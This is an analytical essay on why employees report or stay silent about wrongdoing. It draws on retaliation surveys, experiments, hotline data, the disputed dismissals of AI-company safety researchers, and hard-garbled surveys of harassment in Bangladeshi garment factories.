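Suppose an engineer values stopping the harm at 100 points, doing her duty to report at 3 and avoiding retaliation at 50. She puts the chance of retaliation at 36 percent, roughly the share of reporters in the Board's 2010 survey who said they had faced reprisals or threats, so the right side is 18. She is almost sure that her managers will ignore her, so p is 0.02, the left side is 5 and she stays silent. If a new law halves the chance of retaliation, the right side falls to 9 and she still stays silent. The law would have to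 cut the chance below 10 percent before she would report.

Her colleague in another department has the same values and fears, but his managers sometimes act on what they hear, and he puts p at 0.12. His left side is 15, so at first he also stays silent. Once the law halves the chance of retaliation, 15 exceeds 9 and he reports, although the same law did not change the engineer's decision. Her managers could have persuaded her to report without the law by convincing her that a report had a one-in-six chance of success, which would raise her left side to almost 20.

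Even certainty that a report will succeed may not be enough to make someone report. If the engineer put the harm from retaliation at 300 because she expected never to work in her field again, the right side would be 108, but a report that was certain to succeed would be worth only 103 to her.

The rule treats p and q as separate, although they often depend on the same person. A manager who would ignore a report may also punish the employee who makes it. The rule also leaves out the time and awkwardness involved in any report, even a safe one. Many people never estimate these probabilities at all, because habit and group pressure can settle the matter first. *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally* (Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues, 2013) draws on earlier work that treats silence as the default at work, because people feel afraid as soon as they think of challenging someone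 above them.

### Is futility an excuse for fear?

The early federal surveys offer some evidence that "nothing would be done" isn't mainly a cover for fear. Frightened employees may give it as their reason, and may even come to believe it, because it is easier to admit than "I was afraid". Between 1980 and 1983, however, the share of silent observers who said that reporting was too risky nearly doubled, so many were willing to admit fear. If futility were mainly a cover for fear, one might expect the share who cited it to have risen too, but it stayed at 53 percent, and reporting didn't fall.

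Other figures in the Board's 1984 report suggest that fear discourages reporting. Among observers with 30 or more years of service, 42 percent had reported what they saw, compared with at most 31 percent in any group with less service. The Board's explanation is that many of the older employees could retire and so had less to lose. But employees with long service may also hold higher grades, and reporting was more common in higher grades, reaching 68 percent among senior executives. Part of a senior executive's job is to point out problems, and senior executives can expect people to listen. Stated reasons and differences between groups of employees can't settle the question.

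Krügel and Uhl's experiment made retaliation impossible. Students in Germany played ten rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round a player could take a safe payment of 100 points or try for 150, and each attempt added a 0.3 percent risk that the whole group would lose everything. The other two players saw who had taken the risk and could report that player anonymously for a fee of 10 points. In one version, a report had a 50 percent chance of removing the offender's 50-point bonus and otherwise did nothing. Players used 5.5 percent of their opportunities to report. In another version, a report always cut the offender's payment for that round to 25 points, and players used 27 percent of their opportunities. The fee was the same in both versions and nobody could retaliate in either, so neither the fee nor fear of retaliation can explain the difference.

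In the weak version, players who expected a report to achieve little were right, since offenders took the risk again 81 percent of the time after a report and 84 percent without one. A few participants told Krügel and Uhl that they had not reported anyone because a report couldn't reduce the danger the group already faced.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about efficacy. Krügel and Uhl made the punishment both more certain and more severe, so they can't tell which change mattered. They added the strict version later, with only 60 students, and offenses were so rare in it (44, compared with 651 in the weak version) that each one may have stood out more. Even in the strict version, players passed up most opportunities to report. But the results show that people can stay silent even when they have no retaliation to fear, and they suggest that more people speak up when a report has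 a real effect.

The main evidence against futility, the belief that nothing would be done, as a predictor of reporting comes from Mayer and colleagues. Their survey of employees who had seen misconduct at work found that those who feared retaliation less were more likely to have reported it, but it did not measure futility. Their laboratory study measured both. Each of 116 participants joined what seemed to be an online team competing for $300, but the experimenter controlled the other five members. One of them announced that he had broken the rules by looking up information online. The leader's message had stressed either fairness or winning, and the other team-mates either objected to the cheating or praised it. Afterwards the experimenter asked whether any issues had come up, and 46.6 percent of participants mentioned the cheating. Fear of retaliation helped explain how the messages affected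 reporting, but futility did not, and it had no significant correlation with reporting.

This result is evidence against the importance of efficacy, but it is limited. With 116 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.18 would not be statistically significant. More importantly, the experimenter asked participants directly about problems, so a report took no more than a sentence. When reporting is this easy, a slight sense of duty is enough, and the chance of success has little influence under the decision rule. Mayer and colleagues also varied what the leader and team-mates said, not the chance that a report would work.

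Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that the effect of fear is really an effect of futility, or the reverse. They don't show which effect is stronger, because neither experiment varied the chance of success and the chance of retaliation independently. Surveys can also mix the two, as Oelrich's measure of fear did.

### Rivals and scarce experts

AI researchers have a reason for pessimism that federal employees seldom have. An engineer worried about a reckless training run may think he can persuade his managers to postpone it but still expect a rival company to do a similar run a few months later. This kind of competition lowers B, the value of a successful report in the decision rule. The colleague in the second example decides to report once the law has halved his risk. But if he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway, B falls from 100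 to 30, the left side of the rule falls from 15 to 6.6, and he again decides not to report.

The evaluator who finds a falsified test score doesn't face this problem, because correcting the score is worthwhile whatever other companies do. Competition is therefore another reason to expect more silence about a reckless training run than about a falsified test. The engineer may be too pessimistic, though, because a delay gives people time to find a safer method, and a regulator who learns of the danger can act on the whole industry. Someone who would rather not object also has a motive to believe that a rival would do it anyway.

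Competition can also make a report less likely to change anything, because managers under pressure to release a model have more to lose by listening. This reportedly happened to the OpenAI employees who warned about weak oversight of model testing.

On the other hand, a company that depends on a few experts has good reason to keep them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees showed how much power the staff of a frontier company have when they act together, although they were not reporting wrongdoing. Google's employees had also acted together in 2018 to oppose Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Thousands signed a letter of protest, some resigned, and Google announced it would not renew the contract.

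Individuals have had less success. Labenz lost his place in OpenAI's testing program after he went to the board. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, was much harder to replace. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account gives only one side, but it suggests that even a senior expert may have little influence alone.

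Public cases probably make internal objections look less effective than they are. Outsiders rarely hear about it when a manager delays a release because a researcher objected, but a researcher whose objection fails may resign and explain why in public. Staff in other teams may not hear about the successes either, but they do know that OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements only after the press exposed them. A company that wants its researchers to raise concerns internally could tell all of them which decisions it has changed because somebody objected, without naming anyone.

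## How common retaliation is and how much it deters

An employee who expects a report to work may still keep quiet for fear of retaliation. Published estimates of how many people who report wrongdoing suffer for it range from 15 percent to more than 80 percent. The estimates probably differ mainly because researchers asked different people about different kinds of harm.

### What the published rates count

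In 1992 and 2010, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees whether management had punished or threatened them in the past twelve months for reporting wrongdoing. Among those who thought others knew they had made the report, 36.9 percent said yes in 1992 and 36.2 percent in 2010. This group made up 53 percent of reporters in 1992 and 43 percent in 2010.

*The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US nonprofit, covers 75,495 employees of businesses in 42 countries and appears to be the latest edition. Among employees who had reported misconduct, a global median of 46 percent said they had faced retaliation. ECI counted anyone who said that retaliation had followed "some or every" report, so someone who faced it after one of five reports counts the same as someone who faced it after all five. Jaeger, who writes about corporate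 compliance, gives the same figure for 2020, but ECI's earlier trend reports focused on ten countries, so the match is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The highest figure comes from Whistling While They Work 2, the study of organizations in Australia and New Zealand. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown 2019) reports that 82.4 percent of people who reported wrongdoing had at least one negative repercussion. Informal repercussions such as isolation affected 81.6 percent, and formal ones such as demotion or a bad appraisal affected 48.8 percent. The most common repercussion was stress, and the questionnaire included stress caused by the wrongdoing itself, so a nurse who lies awake over falsified charts would count even if everyone at work has treated her well. HRM Online quotes a narrower figure from the same study, that 42 percent felt managers, colleagues or both had treated them badly.

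| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 and 2010 | Federal reporters whose identity others knew | Reprisal or threat by management in the past year | 37%, then 36% |
| ECI, 2020 and 2023 | Business employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation after some or every report | 46% both times |
| Whistling While They Work 2 | Reporters in Australia and New Zealand | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
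| Whistling While They Work 2 | The same | At least one formal repercussion | 49% |
| Whistling While They Work 2 | The same | Any repercussion, including stress | 82% |

Even figures from one research program can be hard to compare. The first Whistling While They Work study found that 22 percent of public sector whistleblowers felt badly treated, according to the Queensland Crime and Corruption Commission (2007). The second study's public sector figure was 41 percent. Yet mistreatment appears to have changed little in a decade, according to a newsletter article about the second study published by IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission. The researchers presumably counted bad treatment differently the second time.

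### One hundred reporters

The choice of denominator alone can change the retaliation rate several times over. Suppose 100 federal employees tell somebody about wrongdoing, and their experiences match the Board's 2010 results. Other people find out who 42 of them are. Of those 42, 15 face reprisal or the threat of it, and 9 of the 15 suffer actual reprisal. About 21 of the 42, including the 15, get some unpleasant reaction, even if only an unhappy supervisor. The other 58 are never identified and are assumed to escape. Since about 65 percent of people who observed wrongdoing in 2010 told somebody, the 100 reporters represent about 154 observers.

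| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known reporters who got any unpleasant reaction | 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Known reporters who met with reprisal or a threat | 15 of 42 | 36% |
| Known reporters who suffered an actual reprisal | 9 of 42 | 21% |
| All reporters who met with reprisal or a threat | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| All observers who met with reprisal or a threat | 15 of 154 | 10% |
| All reporters who suffered an actual reprisal | 9 of 100 | 9% |

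If the Board had also asked about stress, and these employees had answered as the Australians and New Zealanders did, the rate for the same 100 people would be 82 percent. A researcher who recruited through a support group for punished whistleblowers might meet only the 15 and find a rate of 100 percent. Studies of known whistleblowers have found very high figures. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, cites a survey of 92 whistleblowers in which 63 percent said their employer had dismissed them.

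The useful retaliation rate for someone deciding whether to report depends on whether the report can stay anonymous. The engineer in the decision rule, who put her chance of retaliation at 36 percent, assumed her managers would find out that she had reported. If she thought she was as likely to stay anonymous as the average federal reporter, 15 percent would be a better estimate.

### Forms of retaliation

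About 400 respondents to the Board's 2010 survey said they had experienced reprisal or a threat of it, and most of them reported several forms.

| Form experienced | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Shunning by co-workers or managers | 49% | 64% |
| Verbal harassment or intimidation | 48% | 54% |
| Poor performance appraisal | 48% | 50% |
| Denial of an award | 31% | 47% |
| Less desirable or less important duties | 36% | 46% |
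| Denial of a promotion | 19% | 39% |
| Demotion | 3% | 15% |
| Suspension | 3% | 15% |
| Dismissal | 1% | 9% |

Nearly every form of retaliation became more common, although the overall rate hardly changed. Retaliation may have become harsher, or employees may have become quicker to see a missed promotion as punishment. The figures for dismissal are the least reliable because the surveys missed most people who had left.

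The most common forms of retaliation are also the hardest to address through the law. Federal law prohibits retaliatory "personnel actions", which include appraisals, promotions, pay and significant changes in working conditions. It doesn't cover colleagues who stop inviting someone to lunch. The Australian list also includes withholding the information or resources a person needs to do the job. At an AI company, a manager could withhold computing time or access to an unreleased model and easily describe the decision as a change in priorities.

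Retaliation often begins soon after a report and gets worse. ECI's earlier research found that the first acts usually come within three weeks and others can follow for a year or more. In the studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, criticism, poor reviews and reassignment tended to come first, and job loss and depression later. A survey about the past twelve months will therefore miss some of the worst outcomes, especially if it covers only current employees. Whistling While They Work 2 partly avoids this problem because a quarter of its reporters described what happened at a previous employer.

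### What predicts it

The wrongdoer's rank is among the best-supported predictors of how management treats the person who reports. Brown's team asked people who had reported wrongdoing, and separately managers and compliance staff who had handled reports, to rate that treatment from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In both groups, the average was at least 3.3 when the wrongdoer was an ordinary employee and at most 2.5 when the wrongdoer was a senior manager. The wrongdoer's seniority remained the strongest predictor in both groups after the team adjusted for other features of the case.

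Two of Brown's cases suggest why. Sally McDow, a head of compliance at an Australian energy company, disclosed that managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. Several senior people implicated in the cover-up had roles in the investigation, and the company dismissed her. She took legal action, and the company settled after 18 months. Dennis Gentilin, a trader at National Australia Bank, reported that colleagues were hiding losses, which turned out to be about A$360 million. Everyone associated with the conduct resigned or lost their job, so he had nobody left to fear. He says senior leaders supported him, and he worked at the bank for another 12 years.

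The number of people who knew the reporter's identity predicted repercussions nearly as well as rank did. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal), reporters rated the extent of their repercussions at 1.52 on average when nobody knew who they were and 2.57 when their identity was widely known. People who raised a personal grievance along with a concern about wrongdoing also fared worse. But reporters already in dispute with their managers fared no worse than others after the team adjusted for the other factors. This is evidence against the idea that employers mostly punish people who were already difficult, although it comes from the managers and compliance staff, who may not have known about every dispute.

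All the risk factors together accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how management treated reporters. Someone who reports a senior manager is therefore more likely to be treated badly, but can't predict the outcome with much confidence.

In the studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed, retaliation was also more common when the wrongdoer was powerful and when the wrongdoing was serious. This is discouraging for AI researchers, because the reports that outsiders most need are about serious risks and top executives' decisions. Retaliation was also more common where co-workers, supervisors or top managers were hostile, but this finding is partly circular, because a supervisor's hostility after a report is itself a form of retaliation.

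Gender may matter too. For *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, Rehg, Miceli and colleagues (2008) surveyed employees of a large US military base. Women perceived more retaliation than men, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS. For both sexes, lack of support from others was associated with more retaliation. An experiment by Kundro and Rothbard, described in Whistleblower Network News' *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation*, suggests that the way an objection is worded can reduce retaliation. When a fictional employee, "Kate" or "Kevin", presented an objection as concern for the company's interests, retaliation against women and people with average power fell, and the gender gap closed. An evaluator who finds a falsified test score might therefore do better to begin with the legal risk to the company than with her colleagues'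 dishonesty. But the result may not hold in real workplaces, because people reacting to a fictional employee have no careers or products to defend.

Whether going outside the organization provokes retaliation is less clear. People who report externally often fare worse than those who report internally, but many of them first reported internally and went outside because their managers had punished or ignored them. Rehg and colleagues found that women who had suffered retaliation were more likely to use external channels, but found no such link among men. Surveys that measure both events at once can't establish which came first, and 30 of the 34 studies in the 2025 review collected their data at a single point in time.

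### Fear and experience as causes of silence

Retaliation comes after a report, so it can only affect the employee's later decisions and those of colleagues who hear what happened. An employee who sees wrongdoing but has never reported any is deterred by the retaliation he expects, which may be much more or less than he would face.

Surveys by Oelrich and by Mayer and colleagues asked about real misconduct and found that fear of retaliation was associated with staying silent, though respondents described their fears afterwards. Fear is also common among people asked what they would do. According to Outten & Golden's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), a law firm's page on an Ethisphere survey, 59 percent of the small minority of employees who said they would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. In a 2026 survey for the same firm, which represents whistleblowers,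 a third of American workers said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting, according to Fair Play Talks.

Much of this fear probably rests on hearsay. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, only 16 percent of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting wrongdoing, compared with four in ten board members. Most employees therefore have little direct experience of retaliation, and a few stories can strongly influence what they expect.

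It is much less clear whether experienced retaliation leads to silence. In the United States, retaliation and reporting have risen together, although reporting might be expected to fall as retaliation rises if the effect were strong. According to IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012), the share of American employees who said they had faced retaliation after reporting wrongdoing rose from 15 to 22 percent in the previous two years, and reporting reached a record 65 percent. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put retaliation at 44 percent, double the 2013 figure, and reporting at a new record of 69 percent. Federal employees also reported more wrongdoing and more reprisal in 1992 than in 1983.

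One explanation is that retaliation rates cover only the people who reported. Suppose 50 observers work for fair managers and would face a 10 percent risk of retaliation if they reported, while another 50 work for vindictive managers and would face a 60 percent risk. All of the first group report, but only 10 of the second do. Five people in the first group and 6 in the second then suffer retaliation, so a survey finds a rate of 11 in 60, or 18 percent. The average risk across all 100 observers is 35 percent, but 40 of the 50 people at high risk avoided retaliation by staying silent.

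Now suppose a new law persuades 30 more people in the second group to report, without changing how their managers behave. Five people in the first group and 24 in the second now suffer retaliation, so the measured rate rises to 29 in 90, or 32 percent. The rate can therefore be low because frightened employees are keeping quiet, and it can rise because more of them are reporting.

Retaliation can also provoke further reports. Brown argues that a poor response by management may lead employees who reported wrongdoing to go public. Researchers would have to follow the same employees across incidents to find out how often such a response silences them instead. Few have tried, so the data can't show whether employees punished for reporting are less likely to report again.

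Nearly all of these figures also depend on the reporter's own account. A manager may mark down an employee for weak work, and the employee may blame an earlier report. The Board lists this kind of misunderstanding among its explanations for the federal figures. But an employee may also never learn that she was denied a promotion because of a report, so self-reports can miss retaliation as well as exaggerate it. In the Australian study, managers and compliance staff said that 66.3 percent of the reporters in their cases had suffered negative repercussions, while 81.6 percent of reporters said they had. The two groups were describing different cases, and the managers and compliance staff had reasons to play down the harm, but they still reported it in most cases.

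### Whether protection reduces retaliation

The retaliation rate among known reporters in the federal government was almost the same in 2010 as in 1992, even though Congress strengthened the whistleblower law in 1994 and later required agencies to train staff about their rights. Employees did become better informed. In 1992, 79 percent said their agency had not told them their rights if they faced retaliation, whereas in 2010, 55 percent said it had. People who faced reprisal or threats also became more likely to act. The share who did nothing fell from 45 to 26 percent, and the share who complained to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals, rose from 2 to 9 percent.

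The rate of retaliation among all reporters probably fell because fewer of them were identified. In 1992, 53 of every 100 reporters were identified and about 20 met with reprisal or a threat. By 2010, the numbers were about 43 and 15. The retaliation figures assume that nobody retaliated against unidentified reporters, but they suggest that confidentiality protected federal employees more than any change in how managers treated the reporters they could identify.

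The flat rate suggests that two decades of stronger law did not make retaliation rare, but it doesn't prove that the law failed. Retaliation might have increased without the law, and there is no comparable group of federal employees without it to check against. Better protection may also have encouraged people to make reports that were riskier for them, as in the example of the vindictive managers.

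Most legal protection also comes after retaliation, as compensation or reinstatement, and many people get neither. Griffith University describes an analysis of more than 1,300 Australian whistleblowing cases in 33 organizations, in which more than half of the public interest whistleblowers who suffered serious repercussions received no remedy. Company policies alone may not protect people either. Brown's team found no link between the strength of an organization's written policies and how well its managers thought the process worked in practice. Whistleblowers got better support where people thought the organization rewarded ethical conduct and took reports seriously.

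Early risk assessment has more encouraging results. When someone makes a report, the organization works out who might retaliate, who already knows the reporter's identity and what it can do to prevent harm. It might have a different manager do the reporter's next appraisal.

| Risk assessment | Repercussions, by reporters' account | Repercussions, by managers' and compliance staff's account |
|---|---|---|
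| None | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| Only after problems began | 2.12 | 2.13 |
| As soon as the person reported | 1.58 | 1.53 |

Early assessment was associated with about half the repercussions, measured by how far scores were above 1, the score for no repercussions. With early assessment, that distance was 42 percent smaller by the reporters' account (0.58 rather than 1.00) and 58 percent smaller by the account of managers and compliance staff (0.53 rather than 1.26).

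It is much less certain that the assessments caused the difference. A manager who thinks about a reporter's safety on the first day is probably a better manager in other ways. Reporters who were treated well may also have been more likely to hear about an assessment. The comparison with late assessment is especially weak because those organizations waited until something had gone wrong, so their cases were bound to look bad. An organization could test the practice by introducing it in randomly chosen departments first.

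Early assessment of the risks to reporters is also rare. All 36 organizations that answered a question about it said they did it, but only 8 percent of reporters and 29 percent of managers knew of any assessment in the case they described. Some assessments may have happened without the reporter's knowledge, which would explain part of the gap. An AI company would need few resources to assess these risks, and an employee could ask whether it does so before reporting.

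### Disputed dismissals at AI companies

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). They later published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups about their dismissals and their concerns about AI.

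Each researcher gives a different account of what led to the dismissal. Korbak had been a contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to Koch and his co-authors, who are critics of OpenAI, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

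OpenAI disputes this. It said on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not describe it in detail.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less outspoken employees. An outsider would need to see the investigation's evidence and know how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the same rule, and neither is public. The researchers' accounts are more specific than the company's, so they are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily true.

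OpenAI had also dismissed an executive responsible for product safety policy in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for sexual content. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. In June a former xAI engineer went to court over another disputed dismissal. Unless the parties settle first, a lawsuit can force both sides to produce evidence, so it may establish more than public statements do.

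These cases can't provide a retaliation rate for AI companies because, even if every dismissal were retaliation, nobody outside the companies knows how many employees raised similar concerns and kept their jobs. Three dismissals among 30 people who spoke up would be a rate of 10 percent, while three among 3,000 would be 0.1 percent. A count of dismissals would also miss people who kept their jobs but lost projects or influence.

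Colleagues also don't know how many people have raised concerns, but they still have to estimate the risk of retaliation. Suppose an engineer knows of 20 people who raised concerns, 2 of whom faced retaliation, so she puts the risk at 10 percent. She then reads about three more who were dismissed, and her estimate rises to 5 in 23, or 22 percent. If another 40 people had raised concerns without any trouble, and so never made the news, the right figure would be 5 in 63, or 8 percent. Her estimate could also be too low if other people had faced retaliation that she never heard about.

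The three researchers said they feared that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had chilled a culture of open disagreement. No survey has tested this yet, but a colleague could become more cautious without deciding who is right. If the researchers are right, it is dangerous to be outspoken about safety, and even if OpenAI is right, people whose work involves outside safety organizations can lose their jobs over rules whose limits the company has not explained publicly. Either way, an employee who deals with METR has reason to tell it less.

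## Trust in managers and reporting channels

An employee who is ready to report still needs someone to tell. Suppose the evaluator who found the falsified test score can go to her manager, a company lawyer or a hotline. To use the hotline, she has to know it exists and believe that whoever answers it will keep her name from the people who changed the score, and that those people can't steer the investigation. If the head of testing changed the score and also reads the hotline reports, using the hotline would be a serious mistake. She will also remember what happened when colleagues raised problems, including whether anyone told them the outcome.

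In the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey, many federal employees said that confidentiality and knowing whom to tell mattered to them, which supports some of this. The argument for independence relies more on examples such as Sally McDow's, in which people implicated in a cover-up had roles in the investigation.

### Managers and hotlines

Most people probably start with someone they know. In 2010, about half of the federal employees who saw wrongdoing and told someone told their immediate supervisor. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who covered Edward Snowden's leaks recalls that whistleblowers had usually raised their concerns informally, often more than once, then tried an official channel before approaching the press. Journalists mostly meet people whose managers failed them, so this account shows the usual order of these steps but not how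 often raising a concern informally is enough.

A hotline therefore matters most when employees cannot or will not go to their manager. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, note that the supervisor may be part of the problem, or the employee may fear retaliation or want to avoid being connected with the fallout. They add that executives may be lukewarm about hotlines because anonymous reports can replace conversations with managers, an employee about to lose his job can file a frivolous complaint to gain legal protection, and every report leaves a record that a court could demand.

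Managers hear so many of the reports that their conduct affects more than the case in front of them. In a 2011 study, the business ethicist Muel Kaptein found that employees who rated their organization's ethical culture highly on several measures were more likely to say they would tell management or call a hotline, and less likely to say they would do nothing or report outside the organization. The study measured intentions, however, and people who like their employer may answer every question favorably. Mayer and colleagues have stronger evidence, from actual reports, that an ethical supervisor made more difference when co-workers also behaved ethically. One good manager may therefore not be enough in a team that laughs at complaints.

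### What a high number of reports means

Stubben and Welch obtained data from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider, on nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16 percent business integrity, 12 percent misuse of company assets and 8 percent workplace safety. Only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, although a 2002 law requires public companies to have reporting systems for accounting concerns.

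Companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) is the researchers' summary of an earlier draft covering more than 900 companies. It gives the size of the difference in lawsuits between companies one standard deviation apart in hotline use.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
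|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The difference in lawsuits is modest. A company that would otherwise have faced 100 in a year would face about 96. Stubben and Welch think reports let managers fix problems before they become expensive. That is plausible, but well-run companies may just have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits. In the earlier draft, companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, which fits the second explanation. A company warned early can also placate people who might have sued, so fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean less wrongdoing. And because so many of the reports were about personnel matters, the results are weak evidence of what happens when an engineer reports that a safety test is misleading.

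The data undermine the idea that a busy hotline is a sign of a bad company. If reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. The number of reports also depends on how many observers are willing to make one. Suppose 100 people at one company see wrongdoing and 60 percent report it, while 200 people at a rival see wrongdoing and 20 percent report it. The rival has twice as many observers but receives 40 reports to the first company's 60.

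According to a 2018 article published by NAVEX Global, many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which they could reach by leaving staff unaware of the hotline or uncomfortable about using it. The article also mentions a 2014 survey in which nearly 30 percent of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. NAVEX sells hotlines and has an interest in telling customers that more reports are better, but companies can lower their report counts in this way regardless of that interest.

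Stubben and Welch go too far when they conclude that more reports indicate an effort by management to address problems early. A sudden rise in reports could come from a new training course or from an abusive new director. To tell the two apart, a company would have to ask its staff how much wrongdoing they have seen, and employees who are afraid to report may also be afraid to answer truthfully.

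### Adding false complaints to protect real ones

One solution is to record some answers as "yes" whatever the employee says. Economists call this hard garbling. Suppose a company asks 1,000 workers whether their supervisor has harassed them, and 100 truthfully say yes. The survey system keeps every "yes" but changes one in five "no" answers to "yes".

| Worker's answer | Workers | Recorded as "yes" |
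|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 100 |
| No | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 |

The company sees that 28 percent of the records are complaints. It knows that the system would have recorded 20 percent as "yes" even if nobody had complained, so it subtracts 0.20 and divides by the 0.80 of answers that the system left alone:

(0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

The calculation gives the true rate of 10 percent without showing which workers complained. If a supervisor sees a "yes" next to a worker's name in the data, the chance that the worker really complained is 100 in 280, or 36 percent. The protection is stronger when complaints are rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 workers had said "yes", the system would have changed 196 other answers to "yes", and the chance would be 20 in 216, or 9 percent.

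Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, use a simple model to show why this should lead more people to speak. Let s be the satisfaction a harassed worker gets from saying "yes", b the benefit she expects from a recorded complaint, L the chance that the record leaks, K what retaliation would then cost her, and π the share of "no" answers that the system changes. She says "yes" if

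s + (1 − π) × (b − L × K) ≥ 0

Suppose s is 2 points, b is 3, L is 20 percent, and K is 50 if her supervisor is certain that she complained. With an ordinary survey, π is zero and the sum is 2 + 3 − 10 = −5, so she says "no". If the system changes one in five "no" answers to "yes", a leaked "yes" makes her supervisor only 36 percent sure that she complained. If K falls in proportion, it becomes 18 and the sum is 2 + 0.8 × (3 − 3.6), or about 1.5, so she says "yes". The sum includes the factor of 0.8 because "no" is now less safe, since the system would record it as a complaint one time in five.

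This method gives the company less information about individuals. In the example, 180 of the 280 recorded complaints come from workers who had nothing to complain about, so the company can't fairly punish a supervisor because of one record. Chance also affects the total. If the system decides separately for each worker whether to set the record to "yes", the estimate of 10 percent will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduced this error by fixing in advance that exactly 2 in every 10 records would be set to "yes". In the example, this lowers it to about half a point, but it protects workers somewhat less if the data leak.

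An older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, has respondents randomize their own answers. In one version, a worker rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. But a nervous worker who rolls a 1 can still say "no", and if enough workers do that, a "yes" again points to someone with a real complaint. In theory, then, the method is no better than asking directly. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) tested this in the laboratory. Hard garbling did better than direct questions, as predicted, but the older method also did better than the theory allowed. People apparently follow such instructions more often than self-interest alone would suggest.

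### Harassment in two garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tried hard garbling with 2,245 workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a university institute phoned the workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They asked a randomly chosen group directly. They told the other workers that the system would record a "yes" for at least one in every five workers, so nobody who complained would be the only one.

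| Harassment by the supervisor | Asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Estimate from all workers with hard garbling | Share who had used the company's own channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

The columns cover somewhat different groups of workers, so they aren't exactly comparable. Boudreau and colleagues calculated the last column from workers who said they had been harassed when asked directly and had already reported it inside the factory. If nobody else had reported harassment, the company had heard from about a quarter of the workers who had faced threats or sexual harassment, and a sixth of those who had faced physical harassment. These shares may be too high, because some victims probably said "no" in the protected survey as well.

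The experiment also tested two more familiar ways to build trust. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither significantly increased reporting. This casts some doubt on companies' reliance on friendly compliance officers and promises of discretion, although a few minutes on the phone is a weak test of a relationship that might take years to build.

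We can be less sure that the workers understood the mechanism. The interviewers also told them that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and some may have believed this without understanding the rest of the explanation, a possibility that Boudreau and colleagues raise. They also assume that nobody complained falsely, but some participants in Chassang and Zehnder's experiments made false accusations. False complaints could explain part of the increase, but probably not a near-quadrupling, since workers had nothing obvious to gain from inventing a complaint.

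The company also learned that the problem was too widespread to solve by dismissing a few supervisors. An estimated 72 percent of teams included someone who had faced threats, and 40 percent included someone who had faced sexual harassment. When at least one member of a team had faced sexual harassment, the chance that a second had too was 8 percent, so a company that waits for two complaints before it investigates would miss nearly all of these cases.

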